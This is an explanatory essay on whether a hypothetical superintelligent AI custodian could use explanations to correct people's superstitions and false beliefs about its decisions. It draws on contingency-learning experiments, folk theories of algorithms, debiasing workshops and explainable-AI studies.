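# Could explanations from an AI custodian prevent false beliefs about its decisions?

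## What false beliefs could people form about a custodian's decisions?

A custodian is an artificial intelligence (AI) far smarter than humans that provides for people and makes the decisions that shape their lives. No such system exists, so any conclusions about life under one must be extrapolated from studies of pigeons, students in laboratories, and people who work or keep up friendships through present-day software. Under a custodian, a family might ask for a larger flat and get one within a week, while their neighbours ask for the same and are refused. A road might close, a new medicine might arrive, and a man who wants to move to the coast might be told he can't. The custodian may have an excellent reason for each decision, but the people affected see only what they did and what happened next.

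People in that position would probably come up with their own reasons for the custodian's decisions. Some would be right, and others would resemble the rituals and theories that psychologists have studied since the 1940s, mostly as superstition. An explanation from the custodian might correct these false beliefs or replace them with new ones. Telling true beliefs from false ones requires measuring how much an outcome depends on an act.

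### When an act makes no difference

Psychologists call that dependence contingency. It is the chance of the outcome with the act, minus its chance without it:

ΔP = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act)

To work out ΔP from experience, a person has to count four kinds of occasion: the act with the outcome (*a*), the act without the outcome (*b*), the outcome without the act (*c*), and neither (*d*). Then ΔP = *a*/(*a* + *b*) − *c*/(*c* + *d*). The value is positive if the act makes the outcome more likely and negative if the act makes it less likely. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which ΔP is zero because 80 of 100 patients who take a pill recover, and so do 80 of 100 who do not.

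Suppose a woman under a custodian's care makes 60 requests in a year and writes a note of thanks before 50 of them. The custodian grants 40 of the 50 requests with a note and 8 of the 10 without one, so ΔP is 40/50 − 8/10, or zero. But she remembers 40 times when a note came before a yes, and only 8 when she got a yes without one. If she keeps writing notes for that reason, she has a superstition, which is an act someone repeats, or a belief someone holds, because an outcome happened to follow the act without depending on it. If she believes the notes influence the custodian, she also has an illusion of control, the belief that one's acts influence an outcome when they don't.

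In the usual laboratory version, participants act as doctors. They see the records of 20 to 100 fictitious patients, some of whom take a drug and some of whom recover, and then rate the drug from 0 (useless) to 100. Even when ΔP is zero, people often rate the drug as somewhat effective. Matute and colleagues report that a useless drug gets higher ratings if 75 percent of patients recover than if 25 percent do. Ratings also rise when the drug is used often. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2023), in *Recent advances in the study of the illusion of causality*, explain that this most affects people who want the outcome, because they act at nearly every opportunity and so hardly ever find out what would have happened if they hadn't.

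By this reasoning, superstitions would form easily under a generous custodian, because it would grant most requests and people who cared about the answer would perform their rituals every time. Careful counting could still mislead them, because ΔP measures influence only if nothing else differs between the occasions. If the woman writes her notes mainly before modest requests, which the custodian would have granted anyway, her tally will show a positive ΔP even though the notes have no effect.

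Scarcity can also lead to rituals. In *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026) describe how a community might respond to a drought, beginning with prayer and moving on to sacrifice as the drought continues. Because rain eventually comes, the most extreme act is the most likely to come just before it, and people credit that act with bringing the rain. Someone whose custodian had refused five appeals and granted the sixth might likewise credit whatever set the sixth appeal apart.

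### Pigeons, students and accidental rewards

In the classic demonstration of superstition, *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner reduced pigeons to 75 percent of their well-fed weight and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at a time, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a movement so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting it. One turned counter-clockwise about the cage, another thrust its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their head and body like a pendulum, and the sixth made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it.

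Skinner thought the cause was obvious. A bird happens to be making some movement when food arrives, and the food makes it more likely to repeat that movement. The bird is then more likely to be making the movement when food next arrives, which strengthens the habit. These habits could last a long time. After Skinner switched off the clock, one bird that had learned to hop from side to side hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. He compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to bowlers who keep twisting an arm after releasing the ball.

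*Superstitious Behavior in Humans* (Ono, 1987) found less uniform behaviour in people. Ono gave 20 undergraduates a booth with three large levers and did not ask them to do anything in particular. A timer added a point to a counter, with a red lamp and a short buzz, at fixed or varying intervals of 30 or 60 seconds. Coloured signals also came on, with no consistent relation to the points or to what the student did. Three of the 20 developed lasting superstitions. One followed a few short pulls on a lever with long ones, another touched many things in the booth, and the third showed a bias in responding that Ono called sensory superstition. Most of the others developed no consistent behaviour.

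Researchers still disagree about what causes such results, including those with pigeons. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded second by second what four birds did between meals that came on a timer. Soon after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning or flapping their wings. As the next meal approached, nearly all of them ended up pecking at the wall around the food opening. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, saw no such pecking in their first experiment, but their four birds behaved even more alike. All of them circled away from the hopper after eating and then bobbed, stepped and bumped along its wall until food came again. If chance had determined the movements, they should have differed from bird to bird. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food sets off the food-seeking behaviour typical of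 the species.

Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*, side with the critics. They point out that Skinner published only one quantitative record, and that chickens on a similar timer scratch and peck at the floor, much as their wild relatives do when foraging. But Skinner wrote, in a passage included in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, that he was "quite sure" of the observation and had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, doubted that the later experiments were true replications, because they focused on behaviour that had already settled. That objection has less force against Timberlake and Lucas, whose birds were moving along the hopper wall within the first two sessions. On balance, accidental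 reward looks like a poor explanation of what most of the pigeons did.

Superstition also may not mean that an animal fails to notice what it causes. In 1978 Killeen rewarded pigeons for choosing one key if their own peck had switched off a light and another key if the light had gone off by itself, and they chose correctly on 80 to 90 percent of trials. When they were wrong, they tended to choose the key that brought more food. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), by Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, repeated the experiment with six birds and likewise concluded that bias can make an animal's behaviour depart from the true contingency even when the animal can detect it. People under a custodian could behave similarly. A ritual takes little effort, and someone who depends on the custodian for everything would lose a great deal by dropping one that turned out to work,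 so they might keep it up while half suspecting that it did nothing.

Heltzer and Vyse count Ono's study among the demonstrations that accidental reward can shape human behaviour, whether or not it shapes that of pigeons. Ingvarsson and Fernandez infer from the same 3 students in 20 that the effect, if real, is not very common. The effect may even fade without intervention. *Behavior and illusions* (Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues, 2018) tested ten people individually at a screen that awarded points regardless of their clicks. Over three sessions of about six and a half minutes, eight of the ten clicked less and less, and the average rating of their own control fell from 4.6 to 2.3 on a ten-point scale.

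In another part of the experiment, an accomplice of the researchers clicked as if clicking earned the points while a newcomer watched. The newcomer then took over while another newcomer watched, and so on. In two chains of six people each, 11 of the 12 copied the accomplice's pattern of clicking, and these groups thought they had more control than the people who had worked alone. People under a custodian could pick up false beliefs in the same way, by watching their neighbours.

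People can also invent a rule and follow it without first receiving an accidental reward. Ingvarsson and Fernandez think this explains human superstition at least as plausibly as Skinner's account does. They cite experiments by Aeschleman and colleagues in which some participants had to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen, although nothing they did affected it. The participants who rarely or never saw the word were the most confident that they had found a method. If a custodian hardly ever imposed a restriction, people could become equally sure that their own actions were preventing one.

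### Folk theories of software

Ride-hailing drivers and social media users already live, on a small scale, with decisions whose reasons they cannot see. They form what researchers call folk theories, which are informal ideas about how a system produces its results, and use them to decide what to do. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, followed 25 LGBTQ+ users of social platforms for seven weeks. The paper opens with an invented case in which a woman who has not come out to her family decides that Facebook sends posts to people with matching interests. She fills her posts with tags that should keep them away from her relatives, and for a month this works. Then Facebook changes its system without telling her, and the tags stop working. She may go on trusting her theory even though the tags no longer hide her posts from her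 family.

*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) draws on interviews with 21 Uber and Lyft drivers, as well as driver forums and company announcements. The drivers generally believed that each request went to the nearest car, and Uber publicly described the system in much the same way. Distance did matter most, but assignments also depended on the ratings that drivers and passengers gave each other and on when a driver had logged in. One driver got a request from more than ten minutes away, although he could see three other cars close to the passenger. He blamed a GPS fault and declined the job. Another accepted a pick-up 17 miles away without complaint because so few drivers were out that he assumed he was the closest.

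Both men were being reasonable. The nearest-car theory was partly right, and some drivers used it to avoid drunk passengers, waiting in residential streets to take people to bars rather than picking them up outside. The theory failed only when one of the unmentioned factors decided the assignment, and then it made a possibly deliberate choice look like a malfunction. A decade later, Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine drivers and analysed over a million comments from drivers' Reddit forums for *Rideshare Transparency*. They note that Uber's matching also uses traffic data and keeps apart drivers and riders who have had bad experiences with each other. Drivers still debate whether their ratings, tenure and acceptance rates count as well.

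Folk theories often borrow from human psychology. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 owners of partly self-driving cars, who talked about what the car could "see" and how it coped when too much was happening around it. One thought the system gave up on the empty roads of North Dakota and Montana because it had nothing to look at. Another had noticed that his car would avoid only things that looked like a cone. Such descriptions can be useful without being accurate. One man kept the autopilot off in crowded tourist areas because he thought the crowds would be too much for it, which is sensible whether or not "too much" describes anything inside the software. But the drivers had no good way to check which of their theories were true.

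### Four kinds of false belief

These cases involve different mistakes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The simplest mistake is to think that an act matters when it does not, as the woman who wrote notes of thanks did. Ono's lever-puller behaved as if making the same mistake, though nobody can be sure what he or she believed.

A person can also be right that the decisions follow a rule but wrong about which rule. The driver who blamed the GPS knew that the company assigned rides systematically, but thought that only distance mattered. Similarly, people might notice that a custodian tends to give larger flats to families with children and conclude that it favors them for having children, when it actually considers how long each family is likely to stay.

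People could also form false beliefs about a custodian's motives. In a study of Spotify summarised by Perry and Ammari, Siles and colleagues found that some users thought of the music service's recommendation algorithm as a social being that kept watch on them. Those users were right that the service collects data about them, but wrong to think that a social being was watching. People would be more tempted to think of a custodian this way, since it might well converse like a person and might even have something like motives. If it did, their mistake would be to attribute a motive that it lacks. The man who may not move to the coast could decide that the custodian is punishing him for an old complaint, when it refused because it expects floods.

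Finally, people can be wrong about how well they understand the custodian's decisions. They have an illusion of understanding when they rate their grasp of how something works higher than a test of it supports. A man might say confidently that he knows how the custodian allocates flats, and then do no better than chance at guessing who gets the next ten. Everything he believes about the allocation may be true, but he overestimates how much of it he understands.

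An explanation is the custodian's statement of why it decided as it did. If it works, it does so by changing a person's mental model, their working idea of how a system decides, which they use to predict what it will do. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision, rather than merely sounding plausible. Even a faithful explanation could correct one false belief and cause another.

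Suppose the custodian truthfully tells the man that it refused his move because the risk of flooding on the coast was too high. He might well stop suspecting a grudge, but he might now think that flood risk decides every move. If he then applied to live in a town in the hills and was refused because the hospital there was full, the second refusal would make no sense to him. He might hold this false belief about the rule more firmly than he ever held the suspicion, because it came from the custodian's own explanation. Uber's remark about the closest driver could have misled people in the same way. Experimenters have tried flatly telling superstitious participants that a behavior has no effect, but a similar statement about notes of thanks would not tell the woman what does have an effect.

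A prediction test might reveal this, whereas asking the man if he found the explanation helpful would not. The test asks people to predict decisions they have not yet seen, so it measures their understanding without relying on their own rating of it. Before and after the explanation, the man could guess which of 20 neighbours will get permission to move and say how sure he is. If he becomes surer but his guesses don't improve, the explanation has given him an illusion of understanding.

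The experiments on these questions differ from custody in two ways that limit every inference from them. First, the systems they study are weak. A driver could keep track of distance, ratings and login time if someone listed them, but a person might not be able to use any list of what a mind far beyond ours considers. Second, people can usually refuse. A driver who distrusts a request can let its 15 seconds run out, though this lowers an acceptance rate that the company tracks, and someone who distrusts Facebook can leave. A person under a custodian might have no such way out, and would then lose a chance to learn what happens when they don't go along.

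The sessions are also short. Experimenters often fit all their trials into about half an hour, as Moreno-Fernández and colleagues observe, though one recent study ran one trial a day for 24 days. Custody could last a lifetime, and it is hard to say whether that would make superstitions more or less common. The people who sat alone at Benvenuti's screen lost half of their sense of control in about 20 minutes, so decades of experience might remove most superstitions. But over those decades, parents would also teach the rituals to their children before the children had made any requests of their own.

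## Does being told the truth about a contingency remove a superstition?

The most direct remedy for a ritual would be for the custodian to say, truthfully, that it does nothing. Whether that would work depends partly on why people don't notice this themselves. One reason is that they are usually trying to get an outcome rather than find out whether their actions affect it. Matute (1996), in *Illusion of Control*, gave people an outcome that came just as often whether or not they responded. Those told to obtain the outcome responded at almost every opportunity and developed a strong illusion of control. Others were told to behave like scientists and find out how much control was possible. They responded about half the time and judged their control accurately.

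The people who wanted the outcome had hardly any occasions without a response for comparison, so they were not necessarily worse at reasoning. Someone who asks a custodian for a larger flat is in the same position, because she wants the flat much more than she wants to understand how the custodian allocates flats.

Matute's scientific instructions gave people a reason to want the right answer and advised them to hold back about as often as they responded. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, tried to find out which of the two matters. In their online version of the doctor task, 200 people chose whether to treat each of 30 patients. Seventy percent of patients recovered with the drug and 70 percent without it, so the correct rating was 0. Some participants had an ample budget for the drug. The others thought their budget was limited, although they could have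 treated everyone.

Some participants in each budget group could also earn a bonus of up to £2 on top of their £1 fee, losing two pence for every point their rating was off. In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues announced the bonus just before the rating. In the second, with 199 people, they announced it before the first patient so that participants could plan what to look for. The bonus made no detectable difference in either experiment. The ratings fitted the hypothesis of no effect about six times better than the alternative in the first and about five times better in the second. A tight budget did help. People who thought they were short of money treated fewer patients, saw more recoveries without the drug, and rated the drug lower.

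Vinas and colleagues suspect that participants already thought they were judging the drug sensibly, so the money gave them no reason to change their method. If so, high stakes alone would not make people realize that their rituals don't affect the custodian's decisions.

A third experiment dropped the bonus and gave about half of 200 new participants instructions that described the mistake people usually make, told them to compare recovery with and without the drug, and explained that equal rates mean the drug does not work. People who read the instructions treated fewer patients and gave the drug lower ratings, though the instructions explained only about 4 percent of the variation in ratings. The improvement was statistically significant among people with ample budgets, whose illusions tend to be stronger, but not among people with tight ones. Vinas and colleagues think this is because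 the second group had a weaker illusion to begin with. However, the two improvements did not differ significantly, so the instructions may have helped both groups.

The instructions also gave people a different goal. Those who received them were trying to find out whether the drug worked, while everyone else was trying to cure as many patients as possible. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new goal from that of the advice. This matters for custody because a custodian could easily give the advice, but the person hearing it would still be trying to get the flat.

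### Teaching people how to test

A longer lesson works better. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (Barberia, Blanco and colleagues, 2013) describes an 80-minute workshop for 62 teenagers at a technology summer camp. The researchers first attached a small bar of ferrite to each teenager's wrist and falsely said that it would improve mental and physical abilities. The teenagers solved mazes while wearing it, with nothing to compare their performance against. They then exercised, first without the bar and then with it, so the benefit of warming up looked like a benefit of the bar.

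The instructors then explained what was wrong with these tests and admitted that the bar was useless. They taught the teenagers to ask how many people would recover without a remedy, and to compare cases that were otherwise alike. For example, if a farm in a rainy place uses a fertiliser and a farm in a dry place does not, the difference between their crops may come from the rain.

Half of the teenagers played doctor after the workshop and half before it. Three-quarters of their patients recovered whether or not they got the drug. Teenagers who had already taken the workshop rated the drug 31 on average, compared with 62 for the others, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. They also gave it to fewer patients, 56 percent rather than 75 percent. A second drug did work, raising recovery from 12.5 to 75 percent. Both groups rated it at about 70, so the workshop had not just made the teenagers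 suspicious of everything.

Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, repeated the workshop with 1,668 pupils in 40 Spanish schools, using a metal ring instead of the ferrite bar. Pandemic rules kept classes apart, so the researchers assigned whole classes at random either to the workshop or to a talk on astronomy and space travel. The workshop pupils again rated a useless drug lower than the others did, and recognised a useful one about as well. Six months later, 353 pupils at ten of the schools took a new test, in which they judged whether an injection made hostile aliens harmless. Those who had taken the workshop still had weaker illusions than those who had not.

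Martínez and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.48 straight after the workshop and 0.27 six months later, and calculate that about half of the effect survived. They label these figures *d*, which normally means a difference in standard deviations, but the figures match the rank-biserial correlation calculated from the paper's test statistics. On that reading, if one pupil who took the workshop and one who did not were picked at random, the pupil who did not take it would rate the useless treatment higher about 74 percent of the time at first and 63 percent after six months, counting a tie as half. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

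In *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, Barberia, Tubau and colleagues (2018) gave psychology students a fake personality reading and a number puzzle that tempts people to look only for evidence in their favour. They then explained both tricks and taught the students to look for reasons their first idea might be wrong. The lesson did not mention drugs or control groups, but students who had taken it had weaker causal illusions and believed less in precognition than students who had not yet had it.

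Written advice alone helps less. In *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (Chow, Goldwater and colleagues, 2024), some participants read a page on how clinical trials compare treated and untreated patients, and others also did three short exercises with feedback. Across the first two experiments, the instructions lowered ratings of a useless drug by about 7 points on a scale from −100 to 100. When 80 percent of patients recovered, people who had read the instructions still thought the drug worked. The advice seems to have helped mainly by getting people to treat fewer patients. When the researchers, rather than the participants, decided who got the drug, the page by itself had no detectable effect, and the exercises had at most a small one.

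Chow's participants kept their illusions when good outcomes were common, and good outcomes would also be common under a generous custodian. A printed notice explaining how to test a ritual would probably not be enough, but a workshop in every school might help.

### Telling people the answer

All of these interventions teach people how to find out the truth and leave them to reach the conclusion themselves. A custodian could instead simply tell people that their notes of thanks have no effect on what it decides. The school workshops came close to testing this, because the instructors told the pupils that the ring was useless. But Martínez and colleagues asked the pupils about the ring only before they were told, when 90 percent said that it worked at least a little.

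A custodian could also publish the figures. Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues (2025), in *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions*, told 256 people in Spain about a trial of a headache remedy in which 18 of the 24 people who took it recovered, as did 6 of the 8 who did not (75% in both groups). Participants who saw the patients one at a time rated the remedy 59 out of 100 on average. The average fell only to 54 with a table of the four numbers, but to 45 with a table with happy and sad faces, and to 40 with a tree diagram that divided the patients first by treatment and then by recovery.

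With the faces and the tree, the answers fell into two clusters. Some people saw that the remedy did nothing, while others, given the same picture, still firmly believed it worked. If a custodian published accurate figures on notes of thanks, many readers might still look mainly at the successes that followed a note and conclude that the notes work.

*Reducing demand for ineffective health remedies* (MacFarlane, Hurlstone and Ecker, 2018) comes closer to testing a plain denial. Of its 245 participants, one group received only a basic refutation of the claim that multivitamins work, and another received a full table of how many people reported a benefit and how many did not. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2025) reports that people in this study offered less money for the pills if they had both the figures and an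 explanation for them, namely that modern diets already supply enough vitamins. The comparison group had also heard the refutation, so the result shows that figures and an explanation can add to a denial's effect, but not how much a denial achieves by itself.

A denial alone would leave the woman who got what she asked for 40 times after writing a note wondering why. Barreiro and colleagues describe an experiment by Vadillo and colleagues in which people tried to stop flashes on a screen with a joystick that did nothing. Those who also saw asterisks, which they had been told would end the flashes at once, thought the joystick less effective than the others did. A custodian could likewise give the woman the real reasons for its decisions, such as how many flats were empty. It could also answer her doubts one by one, as AI systems have done in dialogues that weakened people's belief in conspiracy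 theories.

With this method, a plausible but false cause might weaken her faith in the notes as much as the true one would, and she would then have replaced one false belief with another. Her ratings of the notes would look better either way, so only a prediction test could show whether she had learned the truth.

### Checking a ritual for thirty days

People who doubt the custodian's word may want to check it against their own experience. Suppose a man touches his door frame in the morning because he thinks it makes the custodian more likely to give him the afternoon off. Over 30 days he performs the ritual on 27 and gets the afternoon off on 19 of those. On the other 3 days he forgets, and gets the afternoon off on 2 of them. The contingency is then

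ΔP = 19/27 − 2/3 ≈ 0.70 − 0.67 ≈ 0.04

This is close to zero, as it should be if the ritual is useless. But the second fraction rests on only three days, and if one of them had gone differently, ΔP would have been 0.37 or −0.30. The result also does not rule out a ritual that works. If touching the door frame really raised his chance of a free afternoon from one in three to 70 percent, he would still get at least two free afternoons on three days without the ritual about 26 percent of the time.

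He would learn more by skipping the ritual on 15 of the 30 days. If he gets about 70 percent of his afternoons off, this would cut the margin of error on ΔP from roughly 55 percentage points to 33. To cut it to 10 points, he would need about 320 days, with no ritual on half of them. Anyone who believes in a ritual at all would be reluctant to skip it that often. Even the teenagers who had taken Barberia and colleagues' workshop gave the useful drug to more patients than the useless one, though their only task was to judge the drugs. Barberia and colleagues suggest that the teenagers found it hard not to cure people, even fictitious patients.

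No one could see enough cases in a lifetime to learn what affects a decision that comes once in ten years, such as permission to move to the coast. A custodian could work this out almost exactly by pooling the records of millions of people. That is a good reason for it to tell people, although they would then have to take its word.

Seeing a long record of outcomes may not remove a false belief either. In *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019) had people learn about a useless drug from the cases of 288 patients. After every 48 patients, one group rated the drug and estimated how many people out of 100 would recover with and without it. In *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2024) reanalyzed the data from the 75 people in that group. About 41 percent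 steadily lost confidence in the drug, while the other 59 percent believed in it as much at the end as after the first 48 patients.

A second group answered the questions only once, after all 288 patients, and believed in the drug about as strongly as the first group had after 48. The repeated questions may therefore have weakened the belief more than the additional patients did, by reminding people to think about recovery without the drug. This makes it less likely that superstitions would fade over decades of custody. Benvenuti's solitary participants did lose much of their sense of control, but they clicked less and less, so they kept seeing points arrive without clicks. A custodian might get a similar result by regularly asking people how often they get what they want when they skip the ritual.

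### When the custodian predicts the act

The advice so far has been to skip the act half the time, keep count, and compare. Someone could follow this advice perfectly and still reach the wrong answer if the custodian bases its decisions on what it expects people to do. A tally misleads if the occasions with and without the act differ in some other way, as they would if the woman wrote her notes mainly before modest requests. A custodian that acts on its predictions would create such a difference itself.

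Imagine a woman who lights a candle in her window on some evenings because she believes it brings visitors. She tends to light it when she feels lonely. At noon each day the custodian forecasts whether she will light the candle, and it is right nine times out of ten. If it expects a candle, it arranges for a friend to call on 80 percent of evenings. Otherwise it does so on 20 percent. Nothing she does after noon changes its plan. Over 100 evenings she might see this:

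| Forecast at noon | Evenings with a candle | Visits | Evenings without a candle | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | 45 | 36 | 5 | 4 |
| No candle | 5 | 1 | 45 | 9 |
| Total | 50 | 37 | 50 | 13 |

She does not know the forecasts, so she sees only the totals. Friends came on 37 of the 50 evenings when she lit a candle and 13 of the 50 when she didn't, which gives a ΔP of 0.48. Although she left the candle unlit exactly half the time and counted correctly, her evidence supports the false conclusion that the candle works, and more evenings would only make her surer of it. For any given forecast, the candle makes no difference. When the custodian expected a friend, one came 80 percent of the time whether or not she lit the candle, and when it expected none, one came 20 percent of the time either way.

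If the custodian now tells her that the candle has no effect, this contradicts her own careful records, and she might reasonably conclude that the custodian is mistaken or lying. If she believed the statement, it could mislead her. Lighting the candle tonight makes no difference, but if she gave up candles for good, the custodian would learn to expect none, and her visits would fall from about half of all evenings to a fifth. To avoid misleading her, the custodian would have to say that it decides at noon, partly by guessing what she will do. She might then start putting candles out at breakfast to influence the guess, and this new ritual would work if the custodian took notice of them.

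She could reliably test the candle itself by tossing a coin at dusk and lighting the candle only on heads. As long as the custodian could not foresee the toss, it would be no more likely to predict a candle on evenings when she lit one than on evenings when she didn't, and over many evenings her ΔP would settle near zero. Medical trials assign patients at random for the same reason.

In the usual experiments nobody explains why some patients got the drug, so a participant could reasonably suspect that the two groups of patients differed in other ways. To rule this out, Barreiro and colleagues told half of 260 people that a coin toss decided who got the drug, and showed them the toss for each of 48 patients. These people rated the useless drug at 55 on average, compared with 53 among those who weren't told about a coin. People may not see why the coin matters, so a second experiment, also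 with 260 people, explained the purpose of random assignment and admitted only those who could then identify it correctly. This made no difference either, with average ratings of 50 and 48.

The school workshops used the example of the two farms to teach pupils about misleading comparisons. But the tests that followed used drugs and injections whose effects the pupils could judge by comparing two rates. They do not show whether the pupils would have spotted a misleading comparison like the woman's, in which the two kinds of evening differ in a forecast that she never sees.

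### When a true statement goes out of date

Suppose a custodian convinces everyone that notes of thanks have no effect on its decisions, and some years later starts to take them into account. Behavioural psychologists have long thought that instructions make people slower to notice such changes, which they call the rule-based insensitivity effect.

*The rule-based insensitivity effect* (Kissi, Harte and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of a test for this effect. Two groups earn points by pressing the space bar quickly whenever a green square appears. The experimenter tells one group this rule, and the other must discover it by trial and error. Halfway through, slow presses start to earn the points instead. If the instructed group then earns fewer points than the other, its members have apparently kept following the rule after it stopped being true.

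Kissi and colleagues searched the literature and found 20 suitable studies of adults without psychological problems. In all 11 studies that included a comparison group without instructions, people given instructions were more likely to keep doing what had worked before the contingency changed. Kissi and colleagues concluded that the evidence for this effect was only preliminary. None of the 11 studies had checked whether people without instructions were following similar rules they had made up themselves. If they were, the studies did not compare people with a rule to people without one, and it is hard to say what the experimenter's instructions contributed.

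If the effect is real, custody could make it stronger. Earlier work that Kissi and colleagues cite suggests that people are less likely to cling to an outdated rule when the experimenter is not physically present, or when they have enough to gain by abandoning it. A custodian that runs people's homes would, in effect, always be present. People who believed that notes were useless would also have stopped writing them, so they could not discover that notes had begun to work. The custodian could announce each change, which experimenters did not do in most of the studies that reported this detail. But the more reliably it announced changes, the less reason people would have to check for themselves.

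## Do explanations help people predict a system, or only make them feel that they can?

Even if the woman believes that her notes do nothing, she still can't predict what the custodian will decide next. An explanation of a decision might help, because people use explanations to build mental models. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) describe a person who sees a case, the system's decision and its explanation, and then either infers what the system would do in each new case or cannot tell. Chen and colleagues think a good explanation should let people predict decisions in cases beyond the one it explains (generality), and that those predictions should be right (precision).

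The man who wanted to live on the coast has heard that the custodian refused because of the flood risk. Suppose he tries to predict its answers to 20 neighbours who have also asked to move, eight of them to the coast and 12 inland. He expects it to refuse the eight and grant the 12. It refuses six of the eight but grants the other two, because the town they chose is on a cliff. It also refuses five of the 12, because the hospitals near their new homes are full. He gets 13 of the 20 right. If he had heard no explanation and guessed "refused" every time, he would have got 11.

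The explanation was true, but it helped him with only two predictions, and he probably expected to get nearly all of them right. He would have done better to use it only for the coast, where he was right six times out of eight, and to admit that he couldn't tell what would happen inland. But the custodian hadn't told him that flood risk was only one of its reasons.

### Reading too much into an explanation

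Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often people make this kind of mistake. They showed 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four explanations of how computer models judged patients' risk of disease. The models were simple enough that the explanations were certain to be faithful. For each explanation, participants answered one question about something it covered and another about something related that it left open. One chart, for example, showed how important each medical measurement was to the model overall, but not how much each had affected a particular patient's result.

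About 68 percent of people correctly answered the question about what this chart covered, and 85 percent did so for a map of how two measurements changed the prediction. People did much worse on questions that the explanations did not answer. Their best result was 39 percent, for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different to change the decision. The chart and the map were easier to understand than the counterfactual explanations, but people read too much into them more often.

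Those who misread the chart in this way were also more confident than those who saw its limits. People who did well on what the explanations covered were no better at recognising what the explanations left open. If a custodian truthfully said that family size mattered most in its allocation of flats overall, a childless couple might conclude that it had turned them down for having no children, even if the real reason was different.

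### Fuller explanations and simpler systems

If people make mistakes by filling gaps, a custodian could try to leave fewer gaps. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tried this in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* with 17 people and a program that recommended songs. The program found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose among those artists' songs. Each tree was a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. Participants listened to up to eight songs with explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the program had recommended it.

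Kulesza and colleagues call an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. Their soundest explanation showed some of the actual trees, while the least sound gave a single feature, such as danceability, as the whole reason. The most complete explanation included a flow chart of the entire process. They scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10, based on how many correct and incorrect things the person said about the program.

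The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and a middling version to work best. But people who got the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores, and only they correctly described how the program chose songs. Most of those with the middling version scored near the bottom. Sound but incomplete explanations also led to some of the worst mental models, perhaps because people focused so much on the trees that they neglected everything else. People whose explanations were complete but oversimplified did better, though they trusted the explanations least. One of them couldn't understand why the sheet kept going back to loudness. With only four or five people in each group, these comparisons are suggestive at best.

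At some point, all 17 people assumed that the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a full list of what it did use. One woman read the list several times and still asked whether the program considered the lyrics. People might likewise add considerations to any list that a custodian gave them.

How people receive the details may also matter. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, detailed explanations shown all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than summaries. People who could open the details step by step took in more, and reported about as little mental strain as those who read summaries.

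Another approach is to make the system itself simple and let people see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, everyone saw the same 12 New York apartments and the same model estimates of what each would sell for. But some people thought the model used two facts about each apartment and others thought it used eight, and only some participants could see its formula. Participants guessed what the model would estimate, saw its answer, and then gave their own estimate.

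People who could see the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. However, they did not follow those estimates any more closely than other people did when doing so would have helped them. The last two apartments were odd, with features such as three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model got their prices badly wrong. People who could see a formula were worse at correcting these mistakes than people who could not.

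This disadvantage appeared again when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American ones. It disappeared in the third experiment, where people made their own estimate before seeing the model's, and in the fourth among people who were warned that an apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the formula gave people so much to look at that they failed to notice how unusual the apartment was.

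The researchers also went back to the first two experiments and found that people who saw the eight-fact formula were worse at predicting the model than everyone else, including those who saw no formula. Seeing how a model works therefore seems to help people predict it only when the model uses few facts. A custodian might use thousands, and people who saw all of its workings might predict its decisions less accurately than people who saw none.

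### Why people think they understand

An unhelpful explanation does more harm if people don't notice that they still can't predict the system, and people are poor judges of their own understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta.

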